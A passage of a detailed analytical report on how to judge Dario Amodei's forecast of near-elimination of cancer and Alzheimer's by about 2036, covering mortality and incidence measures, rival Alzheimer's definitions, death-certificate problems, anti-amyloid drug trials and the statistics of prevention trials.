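A perfect cure that reached every patient would pass the mortality test but fail the incidence test, because there would still be more than two million new cases a year. Even falls of 78 per cent in both factors would miss the threshold for new cases by a wide margin.

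Incidence is therefore the harder part of Amodei's figure to meet. Judging the forecast by mortality alone may be reasonable on a charitable reading, but anyone who does so should say that they are leaving out incidence.

Preventing 95 per cent of cancer cases would nearly always reduce deaths by about as much. The fall in deaths could be smaller if the remaining cases were unusually deadly. For example, if 60 per cent of the people who still developed cancer died of it, about 63,000 Americans would die each year, a 90 per cent fall.

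The equation can also mislead, because overdiagnosis saves no one but lowers the share of patients who die. A grader should measure deaths directly and use the equation only to work out where a fall in deaths came from.

### Why deaths lag behind a cure

Most people who die of cancer in a given year were diagnosed in an earlier year, so a treatment that works only soon after diagnosis would come too late for them.

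Suppose that patients who die of cancer do so at an even pace over the five years after diagnosis. From 1 January 2033, every newly diagnosed patient receives a perfect cure, but it doesn't help people diagnosed earlier. Deaths in 2033 would still be 90 per cent of their old level, because most of that year's deaths would be among earlier patients. They would fall to 70 per cent in 2034 and 50 per cent in 2035, the last full year before Amodei's deadline, even though every patient diagnosed since the start of 2033 had been cured. For deaths in 2035 to be 95 per cent lower, the cure would have to reach every new patient from about September 2030.

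A cure that also worked on advanced cancer could lower the death rate much faster, because it would save people who would otherwise die within months. This helps explain why melanoma mortality started to fall so soon after the new treatments arrived. For a 2036 forecast, drugs for people whose cancer has spread matter more than equally good drugs for early tumours. Prevention would lower the death rate even more slowly, since many of the cancers that will kill people in 2035 are already growing.

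Philipson and colleagues calculated the value of a hypothetical world in which cancer deaths fall in a straight line from 2030 and reach zero by 2040. Even in that world, deaths would be down by only about half in 2035, and Amodei's forecast would come true roughly four years late.

The death rate, like a period estimate of survival, can make a drug that only delays deaths look better than it is. A low rate in 2035 would be more convincing if it lasted through 2036 and 2037.

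### Life expectancy as a cross-check

Estimates for four wealthy countries suggest that eliminating cancer deaths would raise life expectancy by only about two to four years. Researchers calculate the gain by removing all cancer deaths and leaving every other risk unchanged. Gandjour found a gain of 3.25 years at birth for Germany, and cites earlier estimates of between two and three years for the United States and about four for the Netherlands. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare puts the gain in Japan for 2025 at 3.07 years for men and 2.66 for women in *特定死因を除去した場合の平均余命の延びの推移*. Sun and colleagues removed only the cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69, and found a gain of 1.16 years worldwide and 1.26 in Northern America.

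The gains are small because most people who die of cancer are old and would die of something else before long. We can roughly check the American figure. Philipson and colleagues estimate that 30.7 million cancer deaths would cost 380 million years of life, or about 12.4 years per death. Cancer causes about 20 per cent of American deaths, and 20 per cent of 12.4 years is about 2.5 years.

A 95 per cent fall in cancer mortality should therefore add at least two years to US life expectancy, which was 79.0 years in 2024, unless other causes of death became more common. If the official cancer death rate fell that much and life expectancy did not rise, a grader should check whether doctors were recording the same deaths under another cause, or whether the new treatments were causing other deaths.

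A rise in life expectancy would be poor evidence of success by itself. US life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024, and fewer deaths from accidents and Covid were among the main reasons. Life expectancy can also fail to reflect real progress. It was about 79 in both 2014 and 2024, although cancer mortality fell by about 14 per cent over that decade.

The Japanese ministry's figure, which is recalculated every year, is a more specific check because it isolates cancer. For men, the number of years of life to be gained from ending cancer fell from 3.43 in 2021 to 3.07 in 2025. Some of that fall may be unrelated to cancer, because the figure also shrinks when other diseases kill more people and leave those saved from cancer with less time to live. But if cancer mortality fell by 95 per cent at every age, the figure would drop to about two months.

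## Who counts as having Alzheimer's, and which numbers could fall

A pathologist can usually tell whether someone has cancer by examining a tissue sample. Alzheimer's has no test that all specialists accept as conclusive, and in 2024 two groups published rival definitions of the disease. A healthy woman of 72 with amyloid in her brain has Alzheimer's under only one of these definitions. Millions of people are like her, so a grader has to choose a definition before counting cases.

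### Biology alone, or biology with symptoms

A workgroup convened by the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, defines the disease by what is happening in the brain. Its paper, *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), allows a diagnosis from one abnormal result on an accurate test for a **biomarker**, a measurable sign of a disease, even if the person has no symptoms. The test can be a brain scan for amyloid, certain measurements of spinal fluid, or an accurate enough blood test, such as one for p-tau217, a form of the tau protein.

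Jack and colleagues argue mainly by comparison with cancer. A slow-growing tumour is a disease before the patient feels anything, and they think the same is true of amyloid and tau building up in the brain. They say that the many people who die with these proteins in their brains and their memories intact died of something else before symptoms appeared. They point to people with Down syndrome, who overproduce the protein that amyloid comes from. Virtually all of them have the brain changes by their mid-forties, and one study estimated their lifetime risk of dementia at 95 per cent.

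The International Working Group, a separate panel of specialists, requires both biomarkers and symptoms for a diagnosis. *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024) accepts the comparison with cancer for Down syndrome and for rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's, but not for the ordinary disease. It cites an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9 per cent chance of ever developing Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times the risk of a man without it. Dubois and colleagues see no benefit in diagnosing people with a disease that most of them will never notice. They would instead describe most healthy people with positive tests as "at risk", much as doctors treat high cholesterol as a risk factor for a heart attack.

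The two groups mostly agree about the evidence but disagree about whether a process that often does no harm within a person's lifetime should count as a disease. Jack and Frisoni (2026), one from each side, agreed in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup* that the differences are not "just semantics" and that the field needs a single definition. The definition that requires symptoms is better for judging Amodei's forecast, because the symptoms are what people fear.

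### The same people under each definition

*Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community* (Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) measured p-tau217 in 11,486 blood samples from a long-running population study in Norway. Clinicians had also assessed participants aged 70 and over for dementia and for **mild cognitive impairment**, a measurable loss of memory or thinking that leaves daily life largely intact.

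| People with a positive blood test | Number per 1,000 | Alzheimer's under the 2024 Association criteria | Alzheimer's under the Working Group criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impairment | 100 | Yes | No |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 104 | Yes | Yes |
| Dementia | 98 | Yes | Yes |
| Total with the disease | | 302 | 202 |

Prevalence is 30 per cent under the first definition. Under the second, it is 20 per cent, or slightly less because the Working Group also requires particular patterns of symptoms. It is 10 per cent if we count only people with dementia.

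New treatments would also affect the two counts differently. If a drug cleared amyloid and tau from the 100 unimpaired people but did nothing to prevent dementia, the first count would fall by a third, although nobody would be better off. If another drug protected their memories for life but left the proteins in place, the first count would stay the same, but the second would fall over the years as fewer people developed symptoms.

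### Where the current figures come from

The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) collects the main American estimates, which come from very different kinds of study.

| Measure | Estimate | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over with Alzheimer's dementia, judged by symptoms | 7.4 million in 2026 | Repeated examinations of older people in Chicago, scaled up to the country |
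| The same, with positive biomarkers | 4.4 million | The Norwegian finding that 60 per cent of people with dementia test positive, applied to the 7.4 million |
| People aged 65 and over with positive biomarkers, with or without symptoms | About 19 million | Several studies combined, including the Norwegian one |
| New cases in a year, judged by symptoms | 910,000 in 2011 | The Chicago study |
| Lifetime risk at age 45 | About 20 per cent for women, 10 per cent for men | A study of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, with data to 2009 |
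| Deaths | 116,022 in 2024 | Death certificates |

A grader who started with the 7.4 million in the first row and finished with the 4.4 million in the second would record a fall of 40 per cent even if no patient had improved. The 4.4 million may also be too low. In autopsies and drug trials, 15 to 30 per cent of people diagnosed from symptoms have lacked the biomarkers, which would leave between 5.2 and 6.3 million of the 7.4 million. But the 7.4 million may include many people with other dementias. It is 11 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over, while in a nationally representative survey only 10 per cent had dementia of any kind in 2016.

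The figures for new cases are even harder to reconcile. In 2025 Michael Fang, Josef Coresh and colleagues used a study that followed about 15,000 Americans from the late 1980s to estimate that 514,000 people developed dementia in 2020. That is far fewer than the 910,000 in the table, even though it covers every type of dementia and a later year. They put the lifetime risk of dementia after the age of 55 at 42 per cent. Lifetime risk is a poor measure of progress because it rises when people live longer.

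The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people worldwide had dementia in 2021 and that nearly 10 million develop it each year. It attributes about 1.8 million deaths a year to Alzheimer's and other dementias. Researchers produce such totals by fitting statistical models to local surveys, and many countries have few surveys or none. BMJ Group's *Survival ranges from 9 years at age 60 for women* describes the 10 million as people who receive a diagnosis, but many people with dementia never get one.

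### How blood tests could change the count

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first two blood tests for Alzheimer's in 2025. One helps specialists detect amyloid in patients with symptoms, and the other lets family doctors rule the disease out. The tests are much easier to give than a brain scan or a spinal tap, so doctors will probably diagnose many people they would once have missed.

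Many Americans with early Alzheimer's have not been diagnosed. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that 4.2 million older Americans have mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's, and cites a study in which only 8 per cent of people with mild impairment of any kind had received a diagnosis. If blood tests raised that share to half, doctors would record almost 1.8 million more cases. That increase would outweigh a 20 per cent fall in the number of Americans with Alzheimer's dementia, which would mean about 1.5 million fewer people with the condition.

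A successful prevention drug could increase recorded cases further. Both groups of specialists advise against diagnostic testing of people without symptoms, except in research. But Jack and colleagues say their advice would change if regulators approved a drug that prevents decline in such people. Doctors would have a reason to test millions of people without symptoms. Under the biological definition, everyone who tested positive would be a new case, just as thyroid scans in South Korea led to tens of thousands of new cancer diagnoses.

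Some of the positive results would be wrong. Aarsland and colleagues estimated that only 60 per cent of people aged 70 to 74 who tested positive had the brain changes, compared with 93 per cent of those over 90. Few people in their early seventies have the changes, so even a small error rate among the rest produces many false positives. Up to 28 per cent of participants, depending on age, had results too close to the threshold to classify as positive or negative.

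Even a correct blood test result is a poor guide to when symptoms will begin. *Prevalence of high‐risk plasma p‐tau217 levels and 5‐year transition of risk status* followed 70-year-olds in the Swedish city of Gothenburg for five to seven years. Among those whose p-tau217 was high at both examinations, 16.7 per cent had dementia at the second, against 1.7 per cent of those whose level stayed low. But the high group was small, and five out of six people in it did not have dementia.

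Testing can also make Alzheimer's appear to decline. If doctors test everyone whose symptoms suggest Alzheimer's and give those who test negative another diagnosis, recorded cases could fall by 15 to 30 per cent, even with just as many people unable to look after themselves. Counts of diagnoses are therefore a poor way to judge the forecast. Studies that examine everyone in a sample, using the same criteria each time, are much better.

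### Why death certificates mislead

When someone with severe dementia dies, the doctor's choice of an underlying cause is often arbitrary. A patient who can no longer swallow safely may inhale food and die of pneumonia. One doctor will name Alzheimer's as the cause, another will write "dementia", and a third will name only the pneumonia.

The number of American deaths linked to Alzheimer's varies widely with the method of counting. Death certificates for 2024 attributed 116,022 deaths to Alzheimer's and 303,984 to dementia of any type. A study that compared death rates among people with and without the disease attributed about 500,000 deaths in 2010 to Alzheimer's dementia, counting only people aged 75 and over. The Chicago study suggests that 700,000 Americans who died in 2020 had the disease, though many of them died of something else.

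Differences between states point to the same problem. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that 12.7 per cent of people aged 65 and over in New York and 12.5 per cent in Mississippi had Alzheimer's dementia in 2020. Yet the recorded death rate from Alzheimer's in 2024 was 16.1 per 100,000 in New York and 56.5 in Mississippi, three and a half times as high. The prevalence estimates are modelled from each state's age, sex and racial mix, so they may miss real differences, but most of the gap is more likely due to differences in how doctors fill in death certificates.

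Trends in deaths are no more reliable. Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's rose by 134 per cent between 2000 and 2024, partly because the population aged and partly because doctors became more willing to name the disease as the cause. The death rate fell by 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024, but it was returning to its earlier level after Covid killed many people with dementia in 2020, so the fall is not evidence of better treatment.

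Most patients also have more than one brain disease. In an autopsy study of 447 older people diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia, only 3 per cent had the brain changes of Alzheimer's alone. Another 82 per cent had them together with those of at least one other disease, such as damaged blood vessels, and 15 per cent did not have Alzheimer's at all. Nobody can say with confidence how many of the 82 per cent would have kept their memories if doctors had been able to prevent Alzheimer's but not the other diseases.

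A grader could avoid the problem by counting dementia of every type, but should not then expect a 95 per cent fall. In the Norwegian study, blood tests ruled out Alzheimer's in 19 per cent of people with dementia and were inconclusive in about another 20 per cent. Ending Alzheimer's would therefore leave at least about a fifth of dementia cases, and probably more. Total dementia is still a useful check, because if it hardly changed while recorded Alzheimer's fell by 90 per cent, doctors would probably have relabelled the disease.

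### Falling risk and rising numbers

The risk of dementia at a given age has been falling in some rich countries since well before AI could have had any effect. The longest record comes from Framingham, where researchers have examined residents regularly for decades. Claudia Satizabal and colleagues reported in 2016 that, after adjustment for age and sex, 3.6 per cent of people aged 60 and over developed dementia within five years in the late 1970s and early 1980s. By around 2010 the figure was 44 per cent lower, at 2.0 per cent, but the risk fell only among people who had finished high school.

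In England, Fiona Matthews and colleagues compared surveys of people aged 65 and over in the same three areas, two decades apart. In each survey, interviewers returned after two years to see who had developed dementia. Incidence fell by 20 per cent, mostly among men, though the margin of error ran from no change to a 40 per cent fall. Frank Wolters and colleagues (2020) combined seven studies from Europe and the United States, covering 49,202 people, and found that incidence had fallen by 13 per cent per decade since 1988.

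Better education and blood pressure control are the most likely explanations for the decline in dementia. But Alzheimer's itself may account for little of that decline. The Alzheimer's Association cites a review that found that dementia as a whole became less common among people of the same age between 1977 and 2017, while the incidence of Alzheimer's dementia held steady. The Association also warns that rising obesity and diabetes could reverse the improvement, and says nobody knows whether it has continued since 2018.

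A grader should subtract this trend before crediting AI. If dementia incidence at each age is 13 per cent lower in 2035 than in 2025, the old trend has only continued. For Alzheimer's alone, the safest assumption is no change in incidence.

Total cases will keep rising unless there is a much larger change. *Facts and Figures* projects that the number of Americans with Alzheimer's dementia will rise from 7.4 million in 2026 to 8.5 million in 2030 and 11.2 million in 2040, which implies about 10 million in 2036. A 13 per cent reduction would still leave 8.8 million, more than today. Emma Nichols and colleagues (2022) projected that the number of people with dementia worldwide would rise from 57 million in 2019 to 153 million in 2050, almost entirely because of population growth and ageing.

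### If nobody fell ill after 2032

Amodei's essay was more hopeful about preventing Alzheimer's than about reversing it, so it is worth working out what perfect prevention could achieve by his deadline. Suppose that nobody develops Alzheimer's dementia after the end of 2032, but that no treatment helps the people who already have it. Their number can then fall only as they die. If their risk of death is the same every year, the share still living after t years is

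e^(−t/m)

where m is their average survival in years. With an average of six years, 51 per cent of the 2032 patients would still be living with the disease four years later, at the end of 2036.

The best evidence on survival suggests a slightly shorter time. Brück, Mooldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Time to nursing home admission and death in people with dementia*, combined 235 studies of survival covering more than five million people. Average life expectancy at diagnosis was 8.0 years for women aged 65 and 4.5 years for women aged 85. For men of the same ages it was 5.7 and 2.2 years. According to BMJ Group, the average participant was 79, and 63 per cent were women. If life expectancy falls steadily between 65 and 85, it is about 5.5 years for a woman of 79 and 3.3 for a man, or 4.7 years when weighted by the share of women and men in the studies. People with Alzheimer's live 1.4 years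 longer than people with other dementias, so five years is a reasonable estimate for them.

| Average survival | Basis | Share of 2032 patients still living with the disease four years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Low end of the Alzheimer's Association's range | 37% |
| 5 years | Estimate from Brück and colleagues | 45% |
| 6 years | Round figure | 51% |
| 8 years | High end of the Alzheimer's Association's range | 61% |

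A Norwegian study, *Survival and years of life lost in various aetiologies of dementia*, found that Alzheimer's patients aged 70 survived longer (7.5 years for women and 5.8 for men), but most patients are older.

The assumption of a constant risk of death matters as much as the average survival time. If every patient lived for exactly five years after diagnosis, only those diagnosed during 2032 would still be alive four years later, about 20 per cent of the total. Real patients fall between these extremes because their risk of death rises as they age. On the other hand, these studies measure survival from diagnosis, and many people have had dementia for some time before then.

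If the number of Americans with Alzheimer's dementia fell by 45 per cent, about four million would still have it at the end of 2036, compared with 7.4 million today. At the same pace, a 95 per cent fall would take 15 years, so new cases would have had to stop in 2021 for the number to fall that far by 2036. Deaths would decline no faster, since they would all occur within this shrinking group.

Prevention would first lower the incidence of dementia at each age. In this example, incidence is zero from 2033, but prevalence and mortality in 2036 are still nearly half their 2032 levels. A cure would lower prevalence, because patients who recovered would leave the count without dying. If a survey at the end of 2036 found one million Americans with Alzheimer's dementia instead of four million, about three million people would have either recovered or died sooner than expected. To tell which, the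 grader would need death rates among patients and, ideally, repeat examinations showing that the same people had regained their abilities.

Both measures require researchers to examine large samples of older people, and incidence requires them to examine the same people at least twice. The count of new cases in the 2026 edition of *Facts and Figures* is 15 years old. Unless someone funds new studies that report much faster, the best measure of prevention will not be available by the deadline.

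## What Alzheimer's treatment and prevention trials would have to show

A clinical trial could show that a treatment prevents Alzheimer's years before surveys of older people detect a fall in new cases. No trial has done so yet. Two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, slow the disease in people who already have mild symptoms, and their makers are now testing them in people without symptoms. The first results from those tests should arrive in 2027.

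### What lecanemab and donanemab do

Both drugs are antibodies, proteins that attach to a specific target, in this case amyloid. Lecanemab attaches mainly to small clumps of amyloid that have not yet hardened, and donanemab to the hardened deposits called plaques. The brain's immune cells then clear the amyloid that the antibodies have marked.

In the main trial of each drug, researchers randomly assigned people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia to the drug or a placebo. All had amyloid in their brains. The table compares the two groups on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). For this scale, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then scores six abilities, including memory and personal care. The total runs from 0 (no impairment) to 18 (severe dementia). The lecanemab figures for decline appear in *Path from discovery to recovery*,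 a review of recent treatments.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Treatment | Infusion every two weeks | Infusion every four weeks, stopping once amyloid is low |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
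| Slowing of decline | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

The donanemab trial used a different scale as its main measure, which combines thinking tests with everyday tasks. On that scale, donanemab slowed decline by 22 per cent overall and by 35 per cent among the two thirds of participants with less tau in their brains. In the other third, the slowing was small enough to be due to chance. The drug seems to work better early in the disease, which is the main reason for testing it before symptoms begin.

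About a quarter of the people whose brains swelled on donanemab had symptoms, and investigators attributed three deaths to the treatment. Doctors have since reduced the rate of swelling to about 14 per cent in the first 24 weeks by starting patients on smaller doses.

### Whether patients would notice

Specialists disagree about whether these differences matter to patients. In April 2026, Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The reviewers called the drugs' effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial" after 18 months, and their effect on daily functioning "small at best".

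Many researchers objected that only two of the 17 trials tested drugs that doctors now use. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) quotes Bart De Strooper of University College London as saying that mixing these drugs with failed ones turned progress into "statistical noise". The combined average is indeed a poor guide to lecanemab or donanemab. But his colleague Robert Howard said that even in individual trials, the benefits amounted to around 2 per cent of the range of the scales. The differences in the table are 2.5 and 3.9 per cent of the 18-point scale.

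The donanemab researchers treated a change of 1 point as meaningful for a person with mild cognitive impairment and 2 points for a person with mild dementia. Both average differences are smaller. But an average can hide larger benefits for some people. Over the 18 months, 23 per cent of participants on donanemab moved to a worse stage, compared with 34 per cent on placebo, so the drug prevented or postponed that step for roughly one in nine. Among those with less tau, the researchers estimated a delay of four to seven and a half months, depending on the scale. A family might well value those months, even if nobody could tell from watching one patient that the drug was working.

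The benefit may grow with time. *The Lecanemab Clarity AD Open-Label Extension in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people on lecanemab with similar people from a separate study of ageing. The gap widened from 0.52 points after 18 months to 1.01 after three years and 1.75 after four. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) also reports benefits that increased over three years.

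These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the original trials, because nobody assigned people at random to the treated group or the outside one. People who stay in a drug study for four years may differ from the outside group in ways researchers cannot match. *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease* adds that all participants knew they were taking lecanemab after the first 18 months, and that the researchers reported no hypothesis fixed in advance.

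Figures from ordinary clinics are even harder to interpret. According to PMLiVE's *Biogen and Eisai's Leqembi study shows nearly 83% of early Alzheimer's patients*, 75.9 per cent of 432 patients on lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) stayed stable over an average of 17 months, and 6.6 per cent improved. The study included only people who had received at least seven infusions, so it left out anyone who stopped early because of side effects. The results also need a comparison, because some people stay stable without treatment. In the donanemab trial, 29 per cent of people with less tau had not worsened after a year on placebo.

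### Slower decline is not a cure

Suppose a patient scores 4 on the CDR-SB and worsens by 1.5 points a year. She will reach a score of 10, which means moderate dementia, in four years. If a drug slows her decline by 30 per cent for as long as she takes it, she will reach the same score in 5.7 years. The drug gives her 1.7 more years of better health by delaying moderate dementia, but doesn't prevent it. She still counts as a case throughout, so a drug like this would not reduce prevalence.

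Slowing decline by 100 per cent would stop patients from getting worse, which is the "controlled" reading of the forecast. A cure would have to bring their scores back down and keep them down.

The best new result is still well short of that. Diranersen, a drug injected twice a year, reduces the production of tau. Volpe (2026) reported in November, in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, that phase 2 trial participants on the lowest dose, 60 milligrams, declined 38 per cent less over 96 weeks than those who started on placebo. The difference was 1.09 points, which implies that the treated group still worsened by about 1.8. The 38 per cent slowing was larger than the 26 per cent seen at 76 weeks, and larger than the effect of either antibody in its main trial. But Bell (2026) reported in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* that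 higher doses did no better. If the drug works by lowering tau, higher doses should normally help more, so some of the benefit at the lowest dose may be due to chance, which a phase 3 trial would have to test.

### Trials in people without symptoms

Amyloid and tau begin to change 10 to 20 years before symptoms, according to NeurologyLive's *Designing a Prevention Trial for Alzheimer Disease Using Lecanemab* (2025). Researchers therefore hope a drug with a modest effect on patients could do much more for people whose brains are still largely undamaged. In August, Sperling (2026) listed the main trials and their expected dates in *Can we detect and treat Alzheimer's disease a decade before dementia?*

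| Trial and drug | Who takes part | Main measure | Length | Result or due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4, solanezumab | About 1,150 people aged 65 to 85 with amyloid | Memory and thinking | 4.5 years each | No benefit (2023) |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, donanemab | 2,996 people aged 55 to 80 with a positive blood test | Time until impairment | Up to 6.4 years each | 2027 |
| AHEAD A3, lecanemab | About 400 people with intermediate amyloid | Amyloid on scans | 4 years each | 2028 or 2029 |
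| AHEAD A45, lecanemab | About 1,000 people with high amyloid | Memory and thinking | 4 years each | 2028 or 2029 |
| DIAN-TU, E2814 with lecanemab | Carriers of Alzheimer's mutations | Mainly biomarkers, including tau | About six years in all | 2028 |
| DIAN-TU, remternetug | Carriers many years before symptoms | Amyloid build-up | About nine years in all | 2034 |

The A4 result was disappointing, but it is weak evidence about the newer drugs because solanezumab attaches to loose amyloid and does not clear plaques. The trial did confirm that the people it enrolled were at risk, since those on placebo declined while a comparison group without raised amyloid did not.

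TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 will be the first real test of whether clearing plaques early prevents symptoms. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists 2,996 participants, including about 800 in a one-year add-on study of dosing, which leaves roughly 2,200 in the main comparison. The trial has no fixed end date. Jeffrey Cummings of the University of Nevada explained in BrightFocus Foundation's *Alzheimer's Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) that the researchers will analyse the results once enough participants have developed mild cognitive impairment. Sperling expected a result within a year of August 2026, while the trial registry gives November 2027.

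AHEAD 3-45 consists of the two lecanemab trials in the table. Sperling expects results in 2028, but Syfrah's copy of the registry entry (2020) lists the last visit for the main measure as 21 December 2028, so the results may not appear until 2029.

DIAN-TU, a network run from Washington University in St Louis, studies families with rare mutations that almost always cause Alzheimer's, often before age 60. Carriers usually fall ill at about the age their affected parent did, so researchers can estimate when symptoms would begin without treatment. In 2025 Randall Bateman and colleagues reported on 22 carriers who started taking an antibody called gantenerumab before they had symptoms and took it for an average of eight years. Their risk of developing symptoms was about half what the researchers expected. This is the most hopeful prevention result so far, but the group was too small to rule out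 chance. By then, gantenerumab had failed in two large trials of people with ordinary Alzheimer's who already had symptoms.

Roche plans another large trial, which will test trontinemab in 1,600 people who have no symptoms but are at high risk. Trontinemab is an amyloid antibody attached to a molecule that helps carry it into the brain. The higher of two doses cut amyloid by 99 units in 28 weeks, on a scale where 100 is typical of mild Alzheimer's dementia. Alzheimer Europe's *Long-term Phase Ib/IIa data and prevention trial design for trontinemab* (2026) describes the presentation of the trial design in July. If recruitment takes a year or two and each person takes part for four years, results would arrive in about 2032 or 2033.

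### Why proof takes so long

A prevention trial can only end when enough people have fallen ill to reveal a difference between the groups. Statisticians estimate the number of cases required, across two groups of equal size, as

cases needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln HR)²

where HR, the hazard ratio, is the treated group's risk at any moment divided by the placebo group's. The 42 gives a real effect a 90 per cent chance of showing up, using the usual limit of 5 per cent for false alarms. A drug that cuts the risk by 30 per cent has a hazard ratio of 0.7, so the trial needs about 330 cases. A drug that halves the risk needs 88, and one that cuts it by 80 per cent needs only about 17.

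Suppose 1,000 people take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and each year 4 per cent of those on placebo who are still well develop symptoms. If the drug cuts the risk by 30 per cent, about 192 people on placebo and 138 on the drug will have developed symptoms after 5.3 years, and the trial can end. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

| Yearly risk on placebo | Drug cuts risk by 30% | By 50% | By 80% |
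|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 years | 6 years | 17 months |
| 4% | 5.3 years | 18 months | 4 months |
| 14% | 18 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |

All these times assume that everyone joins on the same day, nobody drops out and the drug works immediately, so real trials take longer. Regulators would also want at least a year or two of safety data in healthy people, however few cases the trial needed to detect an effect.

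The 1 per cent row shows why nobody tests such drugs on older people in general. The 14 per cent row corresponds to the people with the highest biomarker levels in Sperling's data, more than half of whom developed mild cognitive impairment or dementia within five years. A trial that enrolled only such people would produce an answer quickly, but their disease is already well advanced, so a drug could fail in them and still work in people ten years further from symptoms.

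The other way to shorten a trial is to measure a surrogate endpoint, such as amyloid, instead of waiting for symptoms. Donanemab brought amyloid below the usual threshold in 30 per cent of participants within 24 weeks and in 76 per cent by the end of the trial. A trial of a few hundred people lasting a year or two could show an effect that large. The US Food and Drug Administration has already granted provisional approval based on lower amyloid in people with symptoms, and Sperling's outline of AHEAD mentions possibly using scans the same way.

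Donanemab also shows the weakness of this shortcut. It removed most of the amyloid, but decline slowed by only 29 per cent, and tau in the front of the brain built up as fast as on placebo. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to meaningfully benefit people with symptoms. Removing it earlier in the disease might, and TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 could provide the evidence. Until then, an approval based only on amyloid would show that a drug removes amyloid, and a grader should not count it as prevention.

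### Other drugs, a vaccine and healthier habits

Drug companies and universities are trying many other approaches. Cummings and colleagues counted 158 drugs in 192 trials on 1 January 2026, up from 138 drugs in 182 trials a year earlier, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026). Of the 158 drugs, 36 were in phase 3. Ten years ago, a third of the drugs targeted amyloid, 6 per cent targeted tau and 6 per cent targeted inflammation. Each of these targets now accounts for about a fifth. This variety makes the field less dependent on one theory, but it also suggests that researchers do not yet agree on what to target.

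Many of these drugs will fail, including some that look promising. Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, attracted interest partly because diabetics who took it seemed to develop dementia less often. But it had no effect on the progression of Alzheimer's in two phase 3 trials of 3,808 people with early stages of the disease, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Results of EVOKE and EVOKE+ trials show no effect of oral semaglutide* (2025). The trials did not test whether it could prevent the disease in healthy people.

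The evidence for a shingles vaccine is better than that. In 2013 Wales offered the vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933, but not to anyone older. Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues compared people born just before and just after that date, who differed little except in their access to the vaccine. They estimated in 2025 that vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. This comparison is almost as good as a randomised trial. However, it included every type of dementia, not just Alzheimer's, and nobody is sure how the vaccine would protect the brain.

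Controlling blood pressure also seems to help. In a trial of nearly 34,000 people with high blood pressure in rural China, Jiang He and colleagues randomly assigned villages to intensive treatment or usual care. After four years, dementia was 15 per cent less common in the villages given intensive treatment. In the United States, the two-year POINTER trial found that a structured programme of exercise, diet and mental training improved older people's test scores slightly more than a less structured one, but the trial was too short to count cases of dementia.

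Gill Livingston and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 45 per cent of dementia cases worldwide are linked to 14 risk factors that people or governments could change, such as hearing loss, high cholesterol and poor schooling. The estimate assumes that all the links are causal. If it is right, and everyone avoided all 14 risks and had the shingles vaccine, 44 per cent of cases would still remain (0.55 × 0.8), assuming that the vaccine prevents a fifth of cases and that the two benefits are independent. Even that reduction could not happen by 2036, because nobody can change the schooling of people who are now 75.

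### What result would be enough, and when

Most people who will develop Alzheimer's dementia in 2035 probably have amyloid in their brains already, because it starts building up long before symptoms appear. A treatment that stops amyloid from forming in healthy 50-year-olds might eventually end the disease, but it would hardly change the number of new cases before 2036. The remternetug trial, due in 2034, is testing that kind of prevention. Trials in people who already have amyloid are the ones that matter for the forecast.

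The effect would also have to be very large. A treatment that prevented 95 per cent of cases among the people who took it would have to reach about 95 per cent of those at risk to cut new cases by 90 per cent. A drug that cut the risk by 30 per cent would leave 70 per cent of cases even if everyone took it.

The risk of dementia roughly doubles with every five years of age, so delaying the disease by five years would roughly halve the number of new cases at each age. Sperling cites an estimate that such a delay would cut the projected cost to Medicare, the US health programme for older people, by nearly half. But reducing new cases at each age by 90 per cent would require a delay of about 17 years.

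A reasonable test would be whether, by the end of 2030, a randomised trial in people with amyloid but no symptoms has shown that a treatment prevents at least 90 per cent of cases of cognitive impairment over two years or more. That would leave five years for approval and for getting the treatment to patients, which was slow for the first antibodies. Such a trial is feasible. If researchers recruited 2,000 people in 2028 and the yearly risk of developing symptoms was 4 per cent, about 77 of the 1,000 on placebo would develop them within two years, compared with about four of the 1,000 on a treatment that prevented 95 per cent of cases.

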